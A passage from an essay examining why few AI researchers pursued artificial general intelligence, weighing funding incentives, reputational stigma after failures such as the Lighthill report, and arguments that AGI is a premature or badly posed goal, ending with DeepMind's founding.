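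The evidence also concerns methods, not goals. The approaches that lost ground after 2013 included decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models, which are mostly tools for finding patterns and making predictions, and none of which is a design for a whole mind. Koch and Peterson show that competition for the best score can crowd out other methods, but they did not count AGI projects, and their data give no reason to think the neglected methods would have led to AGI.

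### Fewer topics, but broader systems

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked at topics instead of methods. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million papers that researchers had posted online up to August 2020, usually before peer review, and used an algorithm to find the topics in the abstracts. They measured diversity in three ways: how evenly the research was spread over the topics, how different the topics were from each other, and a combination of the two. Evenness and the combined measure rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The difference between topics grew earlier and more smoothly. These results suggest that AI research stopped getting broader, but they are only weak evidence that it became narrower.

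Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with at least one company author to papers with none. In random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, the company papers were less diverse on every measure. They were also cited more, an average of 26 times each compared with 14 for the rest. But when the researchers compared 188 individual organisations and allowed for how much each one published, most of their estimates of the difference were too uncertain to rule out chance. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is descriptive and cannot show that companies caused the stagnation.

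More recent work has found further concentration. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) followed the leading topics at five AI venues from 2017 to 2025. At one venue for language research, papers on large language models went from almost none to about 445 in 2025. Machine translation, previously the biggest topic, peaked in about 2019 and then levelled off. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022, while computer science was concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. Such measures can mistake similar formats for similar subjects. In the same study, health research seemed to have become much less diverse, but a good part of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases.

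This evidence does not clearly support Voss and Jovanović, because "narrow" has two meanings here. A field is narrow if everyone in it studies the same thing, while a system is narrow if it can do only one kind of task. When language researchers left machine translation for large language models, their field became narrower, but they moved from systems that only translated to ones that could also summarise and write programs. A study that measures the diversity of topics would record this as a loss, even though many people would call it a step towards general intelligence. The shift would support Voss and Jovanović only if they are right that language models are very unlikely to become AGI.

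The evidence on industry is similarly ambiguous. Companies have certainly taken over much of AI research. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises an article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who found that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. About 21 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70 percent did in 2020. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from a university. (The research group Epoch AI chose the models by hand, using criteria such as record scores and citations, so the list favours the expensive systems that companies build.)

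Companies do not always prefer narrow work. OpenAI and Google produced 31 of the 95 models, and both have laboratories that say they are trying to build AGI. More than half of the AGI projects in the 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues were also in companies. The growth of industry has made it harder for a professor to build a competitive model, but it has not made general intelligence a less common goal among those who can afford to build such a model.

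### Sakana AI's worry about success

Most of the incentives that Voss and Jovanović describe pull researchers towards narrow tasks. Sakana AI (2026), a company in Tokyo, is worried about a different incentive, which could affect even people who want to build AGI. Its chief technology officer, Llion Jones, co-invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. He argues that the Transformer's success has stifled the freedom that let researchers invent it. The standard components work so well that researchers can keep making progress by adjusting them. Many therefore try to fix known problems, such as false statements and heavy energy use, without looking for a different approach.

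On 18 September 2026 Sakana AI announced its Frontier Intelligence Group, which is meant to give researchers time to look for a new approach to AI. They can work on speculative ideas without having to improve benchmark scores, and the company encourages them to choose research that nobody else would do. It warns that a new approach may at first perform worse than the current one, as neural networks did for decades. Its examples of the group's work include a network whose artificial neurons are more like biological ones, and a training method that updates each part of a network using only local information. The company says this method can train networks with up to 1,000 layers.

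Sakana AI competes for researchers with much larger companies, so it has an obvious interest in sounding adventurous, and it offers no measurements of how much research freedom has declined. But its argument is consistent with what Koch and Peterson found. Unlike Voss and Jovanović, the company accepts that larger versions of current systems might reach AGI, though it would still want systems that learn from as little data, or run on as little energy, as a human brain.

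### What incentives do not explain

Incentives can explain why few people try to build AGI, but that doesn't mean those who did try had a workable plan, and Voss and Jovanović do not claim that most of them did. They say AGI does not exist because no project has combined the right theory with enough money. They write that even projects dedicated to AGI seldom follow an explicit theory that matches what general intelligence requires, and that existing cognitive architectures are too modular and inefficient and lack a deep theory of learning. If they are right, more generous funders would mostly have paid for inadequate designs.

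The decades of loose DARPA grants are a rough test of this view, because Minsky, McCarthy and a few others had money and could largely choose their own problems, with no benchmarks to meet. Koch and Peterson conclude that this freedom did not produce steady progress. The leading groups could not agree on what intelligence was, and methods that worked on toy problems usually failed on larger ones. A supporter of Voss and Jovanović can fairly reply that the computers of the time were far too weak, so the same freedom might achieve much more today. But that would mean weak computers, and not only bad incentives, held back the early work.

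Koch and Peterson argue that AI progressed most dramatically after researchers gave up much of their independence and worked on tasks that funders and companies chose, and that this brought the field closer to its original goal of general AI. In their words, passing the Turing test took "a market for artificial customer service agents, not a theory of a mind". Voss and Jovanović would answer that a system can hold a convincing conversation and still be unable to learn a new job. Other researchers also defend the choice of narrow problems on scientific grounds.

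In the invented example, the company gave up something valuable only if its engineers could have improved the learning method by 5 points every three months. Real AGI groups have rarely been able to show such a rate of improvement. To blame incentives for the absence of AGI, and not just for the small number of AGI projects, Voss and Jovanović would need to point to a group whose general system was steadily improving when a deadline or a lack of money forced the group to stop.

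## The view that past failures made general intelligence disreputable

Some AGI researchers, and several founders of AI, think embarrassment helps explain why so few people tried to build general intelligence. In their account, early researchers promised machines with human abilities and could not deliver them. Funders lost patience, and younger researchers learned that serious scientists do not talk about thinking machines. Even a tenured, well-funded professor might then avoid the subject, because colleagues would think less of anyone who worked on it.

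The evidence consists mainly of four well-known disappointments and the recollections of people who worked in the field.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. Nils Nilsson of Stanford University, who had worked in AI for fifty years, wrote in his history *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that they aimed GPS specifically at human-level AI. In a 1957 talk, Simon said there were already machines that could think, learn and create. He expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

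GPS split a goal into subgoals, and split those again until simple rules could deal with them. One of its successes was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the largest can't move until the other two are out of the way, so moving those two to the spare peg becomes a subgoal. To do that, the program first has to move the smallest disc, which it can do immediately. GPS could also solve puzzles like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. (The answer is 526485 + 197485 = 723970.)

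Pennachin and Goertzel point out that the General Problem Solver did no learning and that its rigid method limited the problems it could handle. It fell far short of what Simon had forecast, but funders did not punish the field for it. DARPA later gave large grants to Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon worked, and to other leading groups.

### The Lighthill report

By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. It wanted an outsider's opinion, so it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers.

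Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, approved of some work on automating practical tasks and some on modelling the brain. He was much harsher about what he called building robots, meaning machines or programs that imitate human abilities, such as stacking toy blocks, without doing a useful job. This work was supposed to unite the field, and he thought it was failing. He found the evidence somewhat encouraging for highly specialised programs and "wholly discouraging" for general-purpose ones. His example of a success was a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, using a great deal of detailed chemistry that its programmers had put in.

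His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible combinations grows rapidly as a program is given more knowledge. A program that tries every combination of three facts must check 1,140 combinations if it has 20 facts, and about 1.3 billion if it has 2,000. A hundred times as many facts requires more than a million times as much work, so a faster computer helps very little. Specialised programs avoided much of this work because their programmers specified which combinations were worth trying.

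Lighthill also considered the best evidence against his view, a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that could discuss and rearrange blocks on an imaginary table. He admired it, but a large computer was barely powerful enough to hold a slow conversation about the blocks. He thought the combinatorial explosion would prevent the method from working on wider subjects.

He predicted that if general-purpose work kept failing, it would lose prestige and then funding. He also made remarks that were unlikely to help its prestige. He mentioned a theory that men do creative work to make up for being unable to give birth, and joked that building robots would be the ideal compensation.

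The council published Lighthill's survey in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), with comments from four other scientists, including the Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie. McCarthy complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. Lighthill made no detailed spending recommendations, but British funding for AI research fell sharply in the following years.

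The report is good evidence that general-purpose AI had a bad reputation with at least one influential outsider. But Lighthill was also scathing about work on several narrow problems. He wrote that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", that handwriting recognition seemed completely out of reach, and that machine translation was the most notorious disappointment. These humiliating failures evidently did not keep researchers away for good. They returned to all three problems once they had better methods, and machine translation became one of the biggest topics in language research.

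### The Fifth Generation project and expert systems

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that were designed for logical reasoning and would eventually converse and translate. The project produced working parallel computers, but they fell far short of these larger goals and found few buyers. Pennachin and Goertzel regard it as an attempt at true general intelligence that failed because its engineers had no theory of how the mind works. They think many AI researchers concluded that trying to combine all the parts of intelligence is a bad idea, when they should have concluded that the attempt must start with a sound theory. They offer no evidence of how many researchers drew either conclusion.

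At first the project made other governments and companies spend more on advanced computing. Nilsson lists three programmes among its effects: a research consortium in Texas called MCC, the Alvey Programme in Britain and ESPRIT in Europe. MCC persuaded Douglas Lenat to leave Stanford and start Cyc there. Britain was again putting substantial money into AI through Alvey only about ten years after the Lighthill report.

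The expert-systems boom happened at about the same time. An expert system is a program that gives advice on one subject, such as bacterial infections, by applying rules its builders collected from specialists. In the 1980s companies bought these systems hoping to save on scarce expertise. Many were expensive to maintain and unreliable on unusual cases, and the market collapsed towards the end of the decade.

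Researchers call the loss of money and confidence that followed these failures an "AI winter". Nilsson recalls that companies and government agencies shifted their funding from AI to computing in general, including research on databases, graphics, networks and data mining. AI researchers made fewer bold predictions and became content to add "bits of intelligence here and there" to other people's systems.

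Expert systems are the weakest of the four cases for the argument, because they were narrow. Their failure gave "AI" a bad name among customers, but it was no reason to prefer narrow AI to general AI. One could just as easily conclude that they failed because they lacked general knowledge, which was more or less why Lenat started Cyc.

### What researchers remember

Nilsson's testimony is the most important because he was a respected insider with no AGI company to promote. He complained that concern for respectability had had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". He had heard colleagues say that AI had finally made solid progress and should not risk its reputation. Partly as a result, he thought, they concentrated on programs that help people think and neglected programs that could think for themselves. Nick Bostrom quotes the complaint in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and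 adds that Minsky, McCarthy and Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory for many years, made similar ones. Ciro Santilli, a programmer who also believes that researchers avoid AGI for fear of looking like cranks, reproduces Bostrom's passage.

But Nilsson also thought the problem was extremely hard. He compared human-level AI to an unclimbed mountain in *Routes to the Summit*, and in an interview for Faggella (2015), *AI is So Hot, We Forgot All About The 'AI Winter'*, he recalled that the early work had "stalled". He had also argued openly for general intelligence in *Eye on the Prize* (1995), published in the AAAI's own magazine, where he predicted that researchers would soon return to it. Nilsson was a senior professor by then and had little to lose, so his example does not show that a graduate student could safely have done the same.

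Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that AGI had acquired "a bit of a bad reputation", as if it were a perpetual motion machine. They thought the comparison unfair, since well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion and no known law rules out AGI. But they first say that few researchers worked on AGI because the problem had turned out to be so hard, and mention its reputation only afterwards. Wang also gives difficulty as part of the reason for the turn to narrow problems, although he describes general-purpose AI as having been something of a taboo.

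Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, blames more recent events. In his letter *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, he recalls that entrepreneurs and business leaders heavily promoted AGI about a decade earlier, some of them arguing that even a 1 percent chance of success would make a company very valuable. The hype made many respectable scientists "shy away from talking about it". He compares this to cold fusion, where repeated false hopes meant that even responsible scientists risked their reputations by discussing it. If he is right, scientists might have been just as wary of AGI had GPS and the Fifth Generation project never existed. His own career suggests that the taboo had limits, since he had helped to organise a workshop on human-level AI at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, nearly 17 years before he wrote the letter.

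Rodney Brooks, a longtime MIT roboticist, disagrees that researchers lost their nerve. He wrote in 2018 that the goal of human-level intelligence had probably attracted most researchers to AI during its first sixty years, and that they had not reached it because it is "a very hard goal". People can enter a field for one goal and spend their careers on another, so Brooks and Nilsson may both be right. Brooks, however, thinks the change happened because researchers accepted what the technology of their day could do.

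All of this is testimony from people with strong opinions about AI, most of whom wanted more work on general intelligence. They are reliable witnesses to their colleagues' reluctance to discuss AGI, but much less reliable about why those colleagues chose other work, since someone who turns down a project may find it more polite to mention its reputation than to say it will fail.

### Stigma and reasonable doubt

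A researcher who avoids AGI because she expects to fail is making a scientific judgement. Stigma affects a researcher's choice only if she wants to try but holds back because of what others would think. An observer who sees only that she works on something else can't tell which reason she had.

Doubt was reasonable for most of this period. In 1972 respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a human, and that machines might be more intelligent than people by 2000. Lighthill reported that most people who had studied the work thought highly general learning systems were unrealistic before the end of the century. They were right, so it was sensible for a young researcher to listen to them and choose speech recognition.

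Stigma and doubt can also appear together. Peter Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry* begins with a company founded in 2005 to reach human-level AI through neuroscience. The article appeared in *Skeptic*, a magazine best known for debunking pseudoscience, where few scientists would want their work to feature. But Kassan, himself a computer scientist, starts from an ordinary reason for doubt, which is that people had been promising human-level AI for decades and it still seemed far away. In his subtitle he calls the quest "futile", which failed forecasts can't justify, because they show only that the forecasters were wrong about the date.

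Surveys could help to separate the two, especially if they asked researchers what they would work on if their colleagues never found out. The closest existing one is a survey of 475 people for the AAAI's report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder, 67 percent of them were in academia and 53 percent in North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reports that 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. It also reports that, when asked about priorities, 77 percent favoured designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent favoured pursuing AGI directly.

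The first result is about methods, and a person can doubt that larger models will become AGI without finding the goal embarrassing. Some respondents may well have changed their minds since, given how much the models have improved. The second result is about priorities, and someone who badly wants AGI could still put safety first. Direct pursuit of AGI was a minority position in 2025, but almost a quarter of respondents is far too large a share for a disreputable one. But the survey took place more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what researchers thought in 1975 or 2005.

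### How the label became an asset

The reputation of general intelligence began to recover before anyone had a system that looked general. Wang dates the change to between 2004 and 2007, when new books and meetings made the subject "less taboo (though still far from popular)". Legg and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010. After deep learning took off in 2012, several large companies began to describe their results as steps towards AGI. By 2020 the label was attractive enough that Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 projects that used it, or a similar one, but had little or no work to show. The AAAI's report (AAAI, 2025) has a separate chapter on AGI, and members of its team began a series of video discussions with the same topic (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025).

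The number of AGI projects barely rose between 2017 and 2020, even though DeepMind and OpenAI had already made the goal much more respectable. If stigma had been the main thing holding researchers back, the number should have risen quickly as the stigma faded. The large increase in investment came later, once language models could do many different things. This suggests that most people had been waiting for evidence that general systems could work.

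A defender of the stigma argument could reply that a taboo can prevent the experiments that would end it. The stigma around neural networks before the ImageNet contest may have had this effect. But the network that won the contest also needed computing power and data that weren't available to Newell and Simon. If researchers had been bolder in the 1970s or 1980s, they would probably have started more AGI projects, but they might not have built a general system much sooner.

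According to the rough estimate from the 2020 survey, the smaller AGI projects employed between 1.3 and 4 percent as many people as published at leading AI conferences. If stigma had kept away half of the people who would otherwise have joined these projects, the figure without stigma would have been between 2.7 and 8 percent, which is still a small minority. Stigma could be the main cause of the scarcity only if it had deterred many times more people than that, and the recollections of Nilsson, Ng and the others do not show that it did.

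## The view that general intelligence was a poor research goal

A researcher with secure funding and no fear of ridicule might still have avoided AGI because she thought it was a poor goal. She might have thought it premature, so that anyone who pursued it directly would learn less than by solving smaller problems. Or she might have thought it badly posed, because nobody could say what would count as reaching it. Better computers and methods can make a premature goal sensible, but a badly posed one has to be restated.

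### What narrow problems offer

Suppose one team is improving a program that transcribes telephone calls, and another is building a robot with a complete artificial mind. The transcription program gets 20 percent of the words wrong. The team finds that half of the mistakes come from calls with background noise, so it trains the program on noisier recordings. The error rate falls to 15 percent, and anyone with the same recordings can check the result and build on it.

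Suppose a team trying to build general intelligence asks its robot to fetch a cup, and the robot brings a vase. It may have misheard the word, failed to recognise the cup or forgotten the request, or the whole design may be wrong. Even if the engineers change something and the robot then brings the cup, they will have learned little about whether it is closer to general intelligence.

Russell and Norvig had this kind of steady, checkable progress in mind when they welcomed the turn to narrower work. Goertzel (2014) concedes that measures of partial progress towards human-level AGI are controversial, though he thinks the finished thing may be fairly easy to recognise, for instance if a robot graduates from university. As Wang and Goertzel explain, he and his colleagues also expect an AGI to need "cognitive synergy", in which different mental processes actively help each other solve problems.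 If so, partial progress would be even harder to measure, because a system with half of the processes might do much less than half as well, and its builders would struggle to tell whether it was promising.

How much cheaper narrow systems are depends on how many tasks a customer has. Imagine that a specialised program costs $100,000 per task, while a general system costs $10 million to build and another $10,000 to teach each task. The two approaches cost the same for n tasks when

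100,000n = 10,000,000 + 10,000n,

which gives n ≈ 111. A customer with one task, or even fifty, should buy specialised programs. And for most of the history of AI, nobody could build the general system at any price.

### The objections of 2007

In *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, a book based on the 2006 workshop, Goertzel and Wang (2007) answered eight common objections to AGI research. According to Wang, critics said that AGI was impossible, that general intelligence did not exist, that general-purpose systems were worse than special-purpose ones, that AI research already included AGI, that it was too early to work on AGI, that AGI was hype, that the research was unfruitful, and that AGI was dangerous.

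Of the objections to AGI research, the claim that AGI is impossible has lost the most credibility. Wang replies that some of these doubts come from misunderstanding what AGI researchers are attempting or what computers can do. He adds that many researchers treat intelligence as a matter of degree, so for them the useful question is how to measure it. Programs that hold conversations and do well on professional exams have removed many of the reasons for thinking AGI was impossible, though they do not prove that full AGI is possible. A critic who wanted to prove it impossible would also have to rule out methods that nobody has invented yet.

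The objection that there is no such thing as general intelligence is partly right, and AGI researchers have accepted some of it. Pennachin and Goertzel write that human intelligence is "not all that general". Most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract, for example, but do much better when the same problem is set in a familiar social situation. In the 2007 book, Wang and Goertzel replied that an AGI only "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". This is a reasonable definition, but an AGI's builders could use the last three words to excuse almost any failure by saying that the system needs more experience. To test the claim, they would have to say in advance how much experience is enough.

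Special-purpose systems still outperform general ones at many single tasks. A dedicated chess program plays much better than a language model and uses less computing power. But in language research, general models have largely replaced separate programs for translation and other tasks. Pennachin and Goertzel could accept that specialisation has advantages. They guess that any AGI with limited computing power will have some specialised abilities, much as people have brain circuits for vision and language.

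Critics who said that AI research already included AGI have a better case now than they had in 2007. At the time, the organisers of the AGI Conference could fairly say that building a general system raised very different problems from building a specialised one. By 2026, several of the largest AI companies said that their aim was to build AGI.

Wang reports that more people now worry about the dangers of AGI, partly because of progress in deep learning. He replies that most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit humanity, and that solving the safety problems requires faster research. The worry, justified or not, does not support the claim that the goal was premature. AGI has to be achievable to be dangerous, so someone who fears it should want researchers to stay away even if direct work on it would be productive.

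The complaints about hype and unfruitful research were fairly accurate about the designs in the 2007 book. In the preface, Goertzel wrote that the "AGI Winter" was thawing, and he was confident that a further volume in two or three years would show dramatic progress in the field. One of the book's experiments had his Novamente system learn to play fetch in a simulated world, with rewards for partial progress. The researchers deliberately used only the system's logic and some simple pattern-finding, so the experiment did not test the whole design. None of the designs in the book became the basis of today's large language models.

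The objection that it was too early to pursue general intelligence has held up best, at least as a judgement about 2007. Goertzel (2007) complained that there had been "distressingly little research" on systems that reflect on themselves and learn creatively, but he also gave a good reason for this, which was that such work was harder in practice than narrow AI and harder mathematically than theories of completely general intelligence. The large neural networks that later changed the field needed far more data and computing power than researchers had then.

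But a critic who says it is too early to work on AGI should also say how anyone will know when the time has come. Legg and his co-founders started DeepMind two years before deep learning took off, which put them in a good position. It can be sensible for a small minority of projects to start early even when most people would be wasting their time, and the field had roughly that minority.

### The case that the goal is badly posed

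Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the goal is still a poor one now that so many people have adopted it. The 16 authors work at universities, nonprofits and companies, including Google and Hugging Face, and they published the paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They describe six "traps" that prevent researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

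- In the "illusion of consensus", people use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal. The authors do not mind disagreement itself. They cite the argument that disputes about the meaning of privacy help the concept adapt to new technology, and they want researchers to argue about AGI just as openly.
- "Supercharging bad science" happens when a goal is so vague that no experiment could count against a claim. If researchers say that a network has "imagination" without defining it, they can interpret many different results as support. They may also explore their data freely and then present what they find as if they had set out to test it.
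- "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on values. Calling something intelligent, like calling someone healthy, involves a judgement about which abilities are desirable. The authors think that mathematical definitions such as Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence" leave this judgement unexamined.
- In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives make a goal popular without good reasons. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which makes economic value the main measure of success.
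- "Generality debt" builds up when researchers promise a general tool and so put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. The authors list eight meanings of "general", including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts, and whether it can handle tasks unlike those in its training.
- "Normalized exclusion" means leaving out people whom the technology will affect and experts from other fields. The few companies that can afford enough computing power have a great influence on the goals. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

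Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the single goal of general intelligence with many specific ones, dividing computing power more evenly among them, and giving users, affected communities and people from other disciplines a say. They suggest supporting and benefiting human beings as the goal for researchers who still want a single one.

The argument about bad science is persuasive because a vague goal can make a weak claim harder to refute. But several of the traps also affect narrow research. One of the paper's main examples of a goal lottery is chasing the top score on a benchmark, which people did for decades without mentioning AGI. The paper does not measure how much worse AGI makes any of these problems, and it acknowledges that a better account of AGI might avoid them. The goal it proposes instead is at least as vague as AGI, although the paper replies that researchers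 have established methods for checking whether a product meets people's needs.

The pluralism that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend would have favoured more AGI research for much of its history, when such projects were scarce. They cite the long neglect of deep learning as an example of the field sidelining an approach for bad reasons. They give good reasons not to make AGI the goal of a whole field, but those reasons do not justify so few people having pursued it.

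Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Science Friday's *'Artificial General Intelligence' Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025) that people had defined AGI in so many ways that the term had almost lost any rigorous meaning. She told Scientific American that it became popular among computer scientists who were frustrated by the narrowing of their field in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They wanted machines with something like the range of human intelligence. Companies such as OpenAI later limited the goal to "cognitive tasks", which leaves out physical work such as plumbing and roofing.

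Mitchell also doubts that humans have general intelligence, since their abilities suit the environments they live in. And she thinks people are bad at recognising which abilities require general intelligence. Before Deep Blue, for example, many believed that a machine would need it to play chess better than any human.

In January 2025 she correctly predicted that people would try to redefine AGI "into existence" by the end of the year. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. Toner explains that definitions have come to matter so much because AI's abilities are very uneven, so it could meet one definition many years before another. If AI had progressed smoothly, say from mouse to chimpanzee to human, it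 might have met all of them at about the same time.

### Working with several definitions

Wang does not think researchers need to agree on a definition. In a 2007 talk in Shanghai, he said the various goals of AI research were all scientifically valid, although they lead to quite different results. His current introduction sorts these goals by the aspect of human intelligence researchers are trying to reproduce.

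| What researchers try to reproduce | Example | Difficulty, according to Wang |
|---|---|---|
| The structure of the brain | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model based on the neocortex | Some biological details may be impossible or unnecessary to copy |
| Human behaviour | ChatGPT | Some psychological and social factors may be impossible or unnecessary to copy |
| The ability to solve hard practical problems | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | No particular problem defines intelligence, and specialised solutions are inflexible |
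| Mental functions, such as learning and planning | Soar | Existing techniques do not work together easily |
| General principles of rationality | AIXI and NARS | Intelligence may have too many aspects for one theory |

Each of these goals can guide research. Someone who copies the structure of the brain can compare a model with what neuroscientists observe. Wang wants systems that adapt to their environment despite having too little knowledge and too few resources, so he can test how well NARS solves a problem with limited information and time. Neither researcher needs the other to accept a definition first. One chapter of the 2007 book collected about 70 definitions of intelligence, and the other contributors continued to design systems without agreeing on one.

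This is a good defence of individual projects but a weaker defence of the field. Wang says that the best way to achieve one of these goals is usually not a good way to achieve the others. A better brain model may therefore not help someone improving Soar. Unlike the team that transcribes telephone calls, these projects have no common measure that a funder could use to choose between them.

AGI researchers have been trying for some time to find a common measure of progress. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) drew on discussions of a shared roadmap and adopted what they called a pragmatic goal for measuring progress. Goertzel, a co-author, still considered measures of partial progress problematic two years later.

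Google DeepMind has more recently proposed a scale that compares a system with people skilled at the task in question, as Benjamin Todd describes in *Do we already have AGI?*. "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks, "expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile, and "superintelligent AI" beats everyone. The tasks include planning and judging one's own work. In a 2025 update, the DeepMind researchers said AI had reached only "emerging AGI", the level below competent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that this proposal arguably avoids the illusion of consensus, because it separates disagreements about goals, predictions and risks.

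The scale still doesn't specify whether a system must reach a given level on average or on every task. Suppose a system does better than 95 percent of skilled translators, 60 percent of programmers and 10 percent of event planners. Its average is 55, so it would count as competent on average, but not if it had to reach the 50th percentile on every task. With abilities as uneven as Toner describes, the choice could change the date of AGI by years.

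François Chollet, a former Google engineer, focused on how well a system learns something new. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, his test ARC-AGI, released in 2019, gives an AI model a few examples of patterns made of coloured squares. The model must work out what they have in common and produce a new grid that completes the pattern. Chollet has also proposed that AGI can be recognised when people can no longer invent tests that are easy for humans but impossible for AI.

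ARC-AGI is a better test of learning than a quiz on facts that a model may have memorised. But its puzzles all belong to one family of tasks, so a high score is limited evidence of general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also doubt that ARC-AGI's benefits outweigh its harm, because companies now compete for the top score as they do on other benchmarks. Even so, both proposals make claims about AGI easier to check. If a company first says which tasks it means by "competent AGI", others can disprove a false claim to have built one.

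### Whether narrow progress adds up

Researchers can defend narrow work by arguing that it will eventually contribute to general intelligence. Wang told Emerj, an AI research and media company, that most AI researchers think either that it is too early to talk about real AGI or that someone has to build all the parts first. He believes that building the parts first will fail because AGI "won't work if you cut it into pieces".

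A program that labels photographs illustrates his worry. If its score depends only on naming the main object, it can ignore where a cup is standing, which way the handle points and whether there is coffee in it. A robot that has to pick up the cup needs all three facts. The robot also has information that the labelling program never gets, such as a record of putting a cup on the table a minute ago. The cup is probably still there, and this could help the robot recognise it in poor light.

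To use such expectations, engineers may have to change how the recognition program works internally, which is much harder than connecting it to a memory. Most recognition programs of the time passed information in one direction, from the image to the label. Wang and Goertzel describe a design by Tsvi Achler in which information also flowed back, which was meant to let the system's expectations influence what it recognised.

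Pennachin and Goertzel tried to combine ideas from several kinds of AI in Novamente and found that they had to reinvent most of those ideas. They concluded that simply connecting modules from different approaches was unworkable. Their experience is useful evidence, but it comes from one project, and they were promoting an integrated design of their own.

Other AGI researchers were more optimistic about existing algorithms. One chapter of the 2007 book starts from the hypothesis that these algorithms already show most characteristics of human-level intelligence, although no single algorithm shows all of them. The remaining task would be to combine them so that they make up for each other's weaknesses. Another chapter argues almost the reverse, that in many complex systems it is practically impossible to work out the behaviour of the whole from the rules that govern the parts. It recommends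 that AI researchers experiment systematically to find out how changes to the parts affect the whole.

The optimists would have strong evidence if engineers could take a vision program, a planner and a memory built by separate teams, connect them with little redesign, and get a system that handled tasks none of the teams had prepared for. If skilled engineers kept trying this and had to rebuild the parts each time, that would be evidence against the optimists. A system designed as a whole would also be evidence against them if it did better on unfamiliar tasks even though its vision and planning, tested separately, were worse than the best specialised programs. For a fair comparison, both groups would need similar amounts of money and computing power.

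The history of large language models does not fit either side's expectations very well. Nobody made them by connecting a translator to a summariser and a program that answers questions. But they rely heavily on narrow research. The contest that made large neural networks popular was about labelling photographs, and Jones and his colleagues developed the Transformer mainly for machine translation. Other people could use the techniques from this research for different tasks.

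Much other narrow work had no such use. The method that Deep Blue's engineers devised for scoring chess positions worked extremely well for chess but did not help anyone working on translation. A researcher who chose a narrow problem in the hope of contributing to AGI was therefore also gambling that it could be solved with a method that worked elsewhere.

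## The view that AGI projects are now common

By 2026 some of the world's most valuable private companies said they were building AGI, and investors had put tens of billions of dollars into newer laboratories, many with similar ambitions. On the view that AGI projects are now common, they were scarce only until researchers found a method that worked on many tasks, and anyone who still counts just a handful is using a very strict definition. DeepMind and OpenAI, the two companies that did most to make AGI a common goal, both began as small groups with nothing to sell.

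### How DeepMind and OpenAI began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had designed video games and then trained as a neuroscientist, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. Few investors wanted to back a company with such a distant goal, so the founders looked for rich people who already took the subject seriously. They met Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, through a conference on the future of AI, and Hassabis got his attention by talking about chess instead of making a sales pitch. Thiel's venture fund invested about £1.4 million. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped build Skype, also invested.

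Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, calls DeepMind the first company whose main mission was to create AI that could rival or exceed human intelligence. This overlooks Goertzel's Webmind, which had tried to build a thinking machine in the late 1990s. DeepMind later got far more money than Webmind, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders gave up their independence and gained access to Google's computers.

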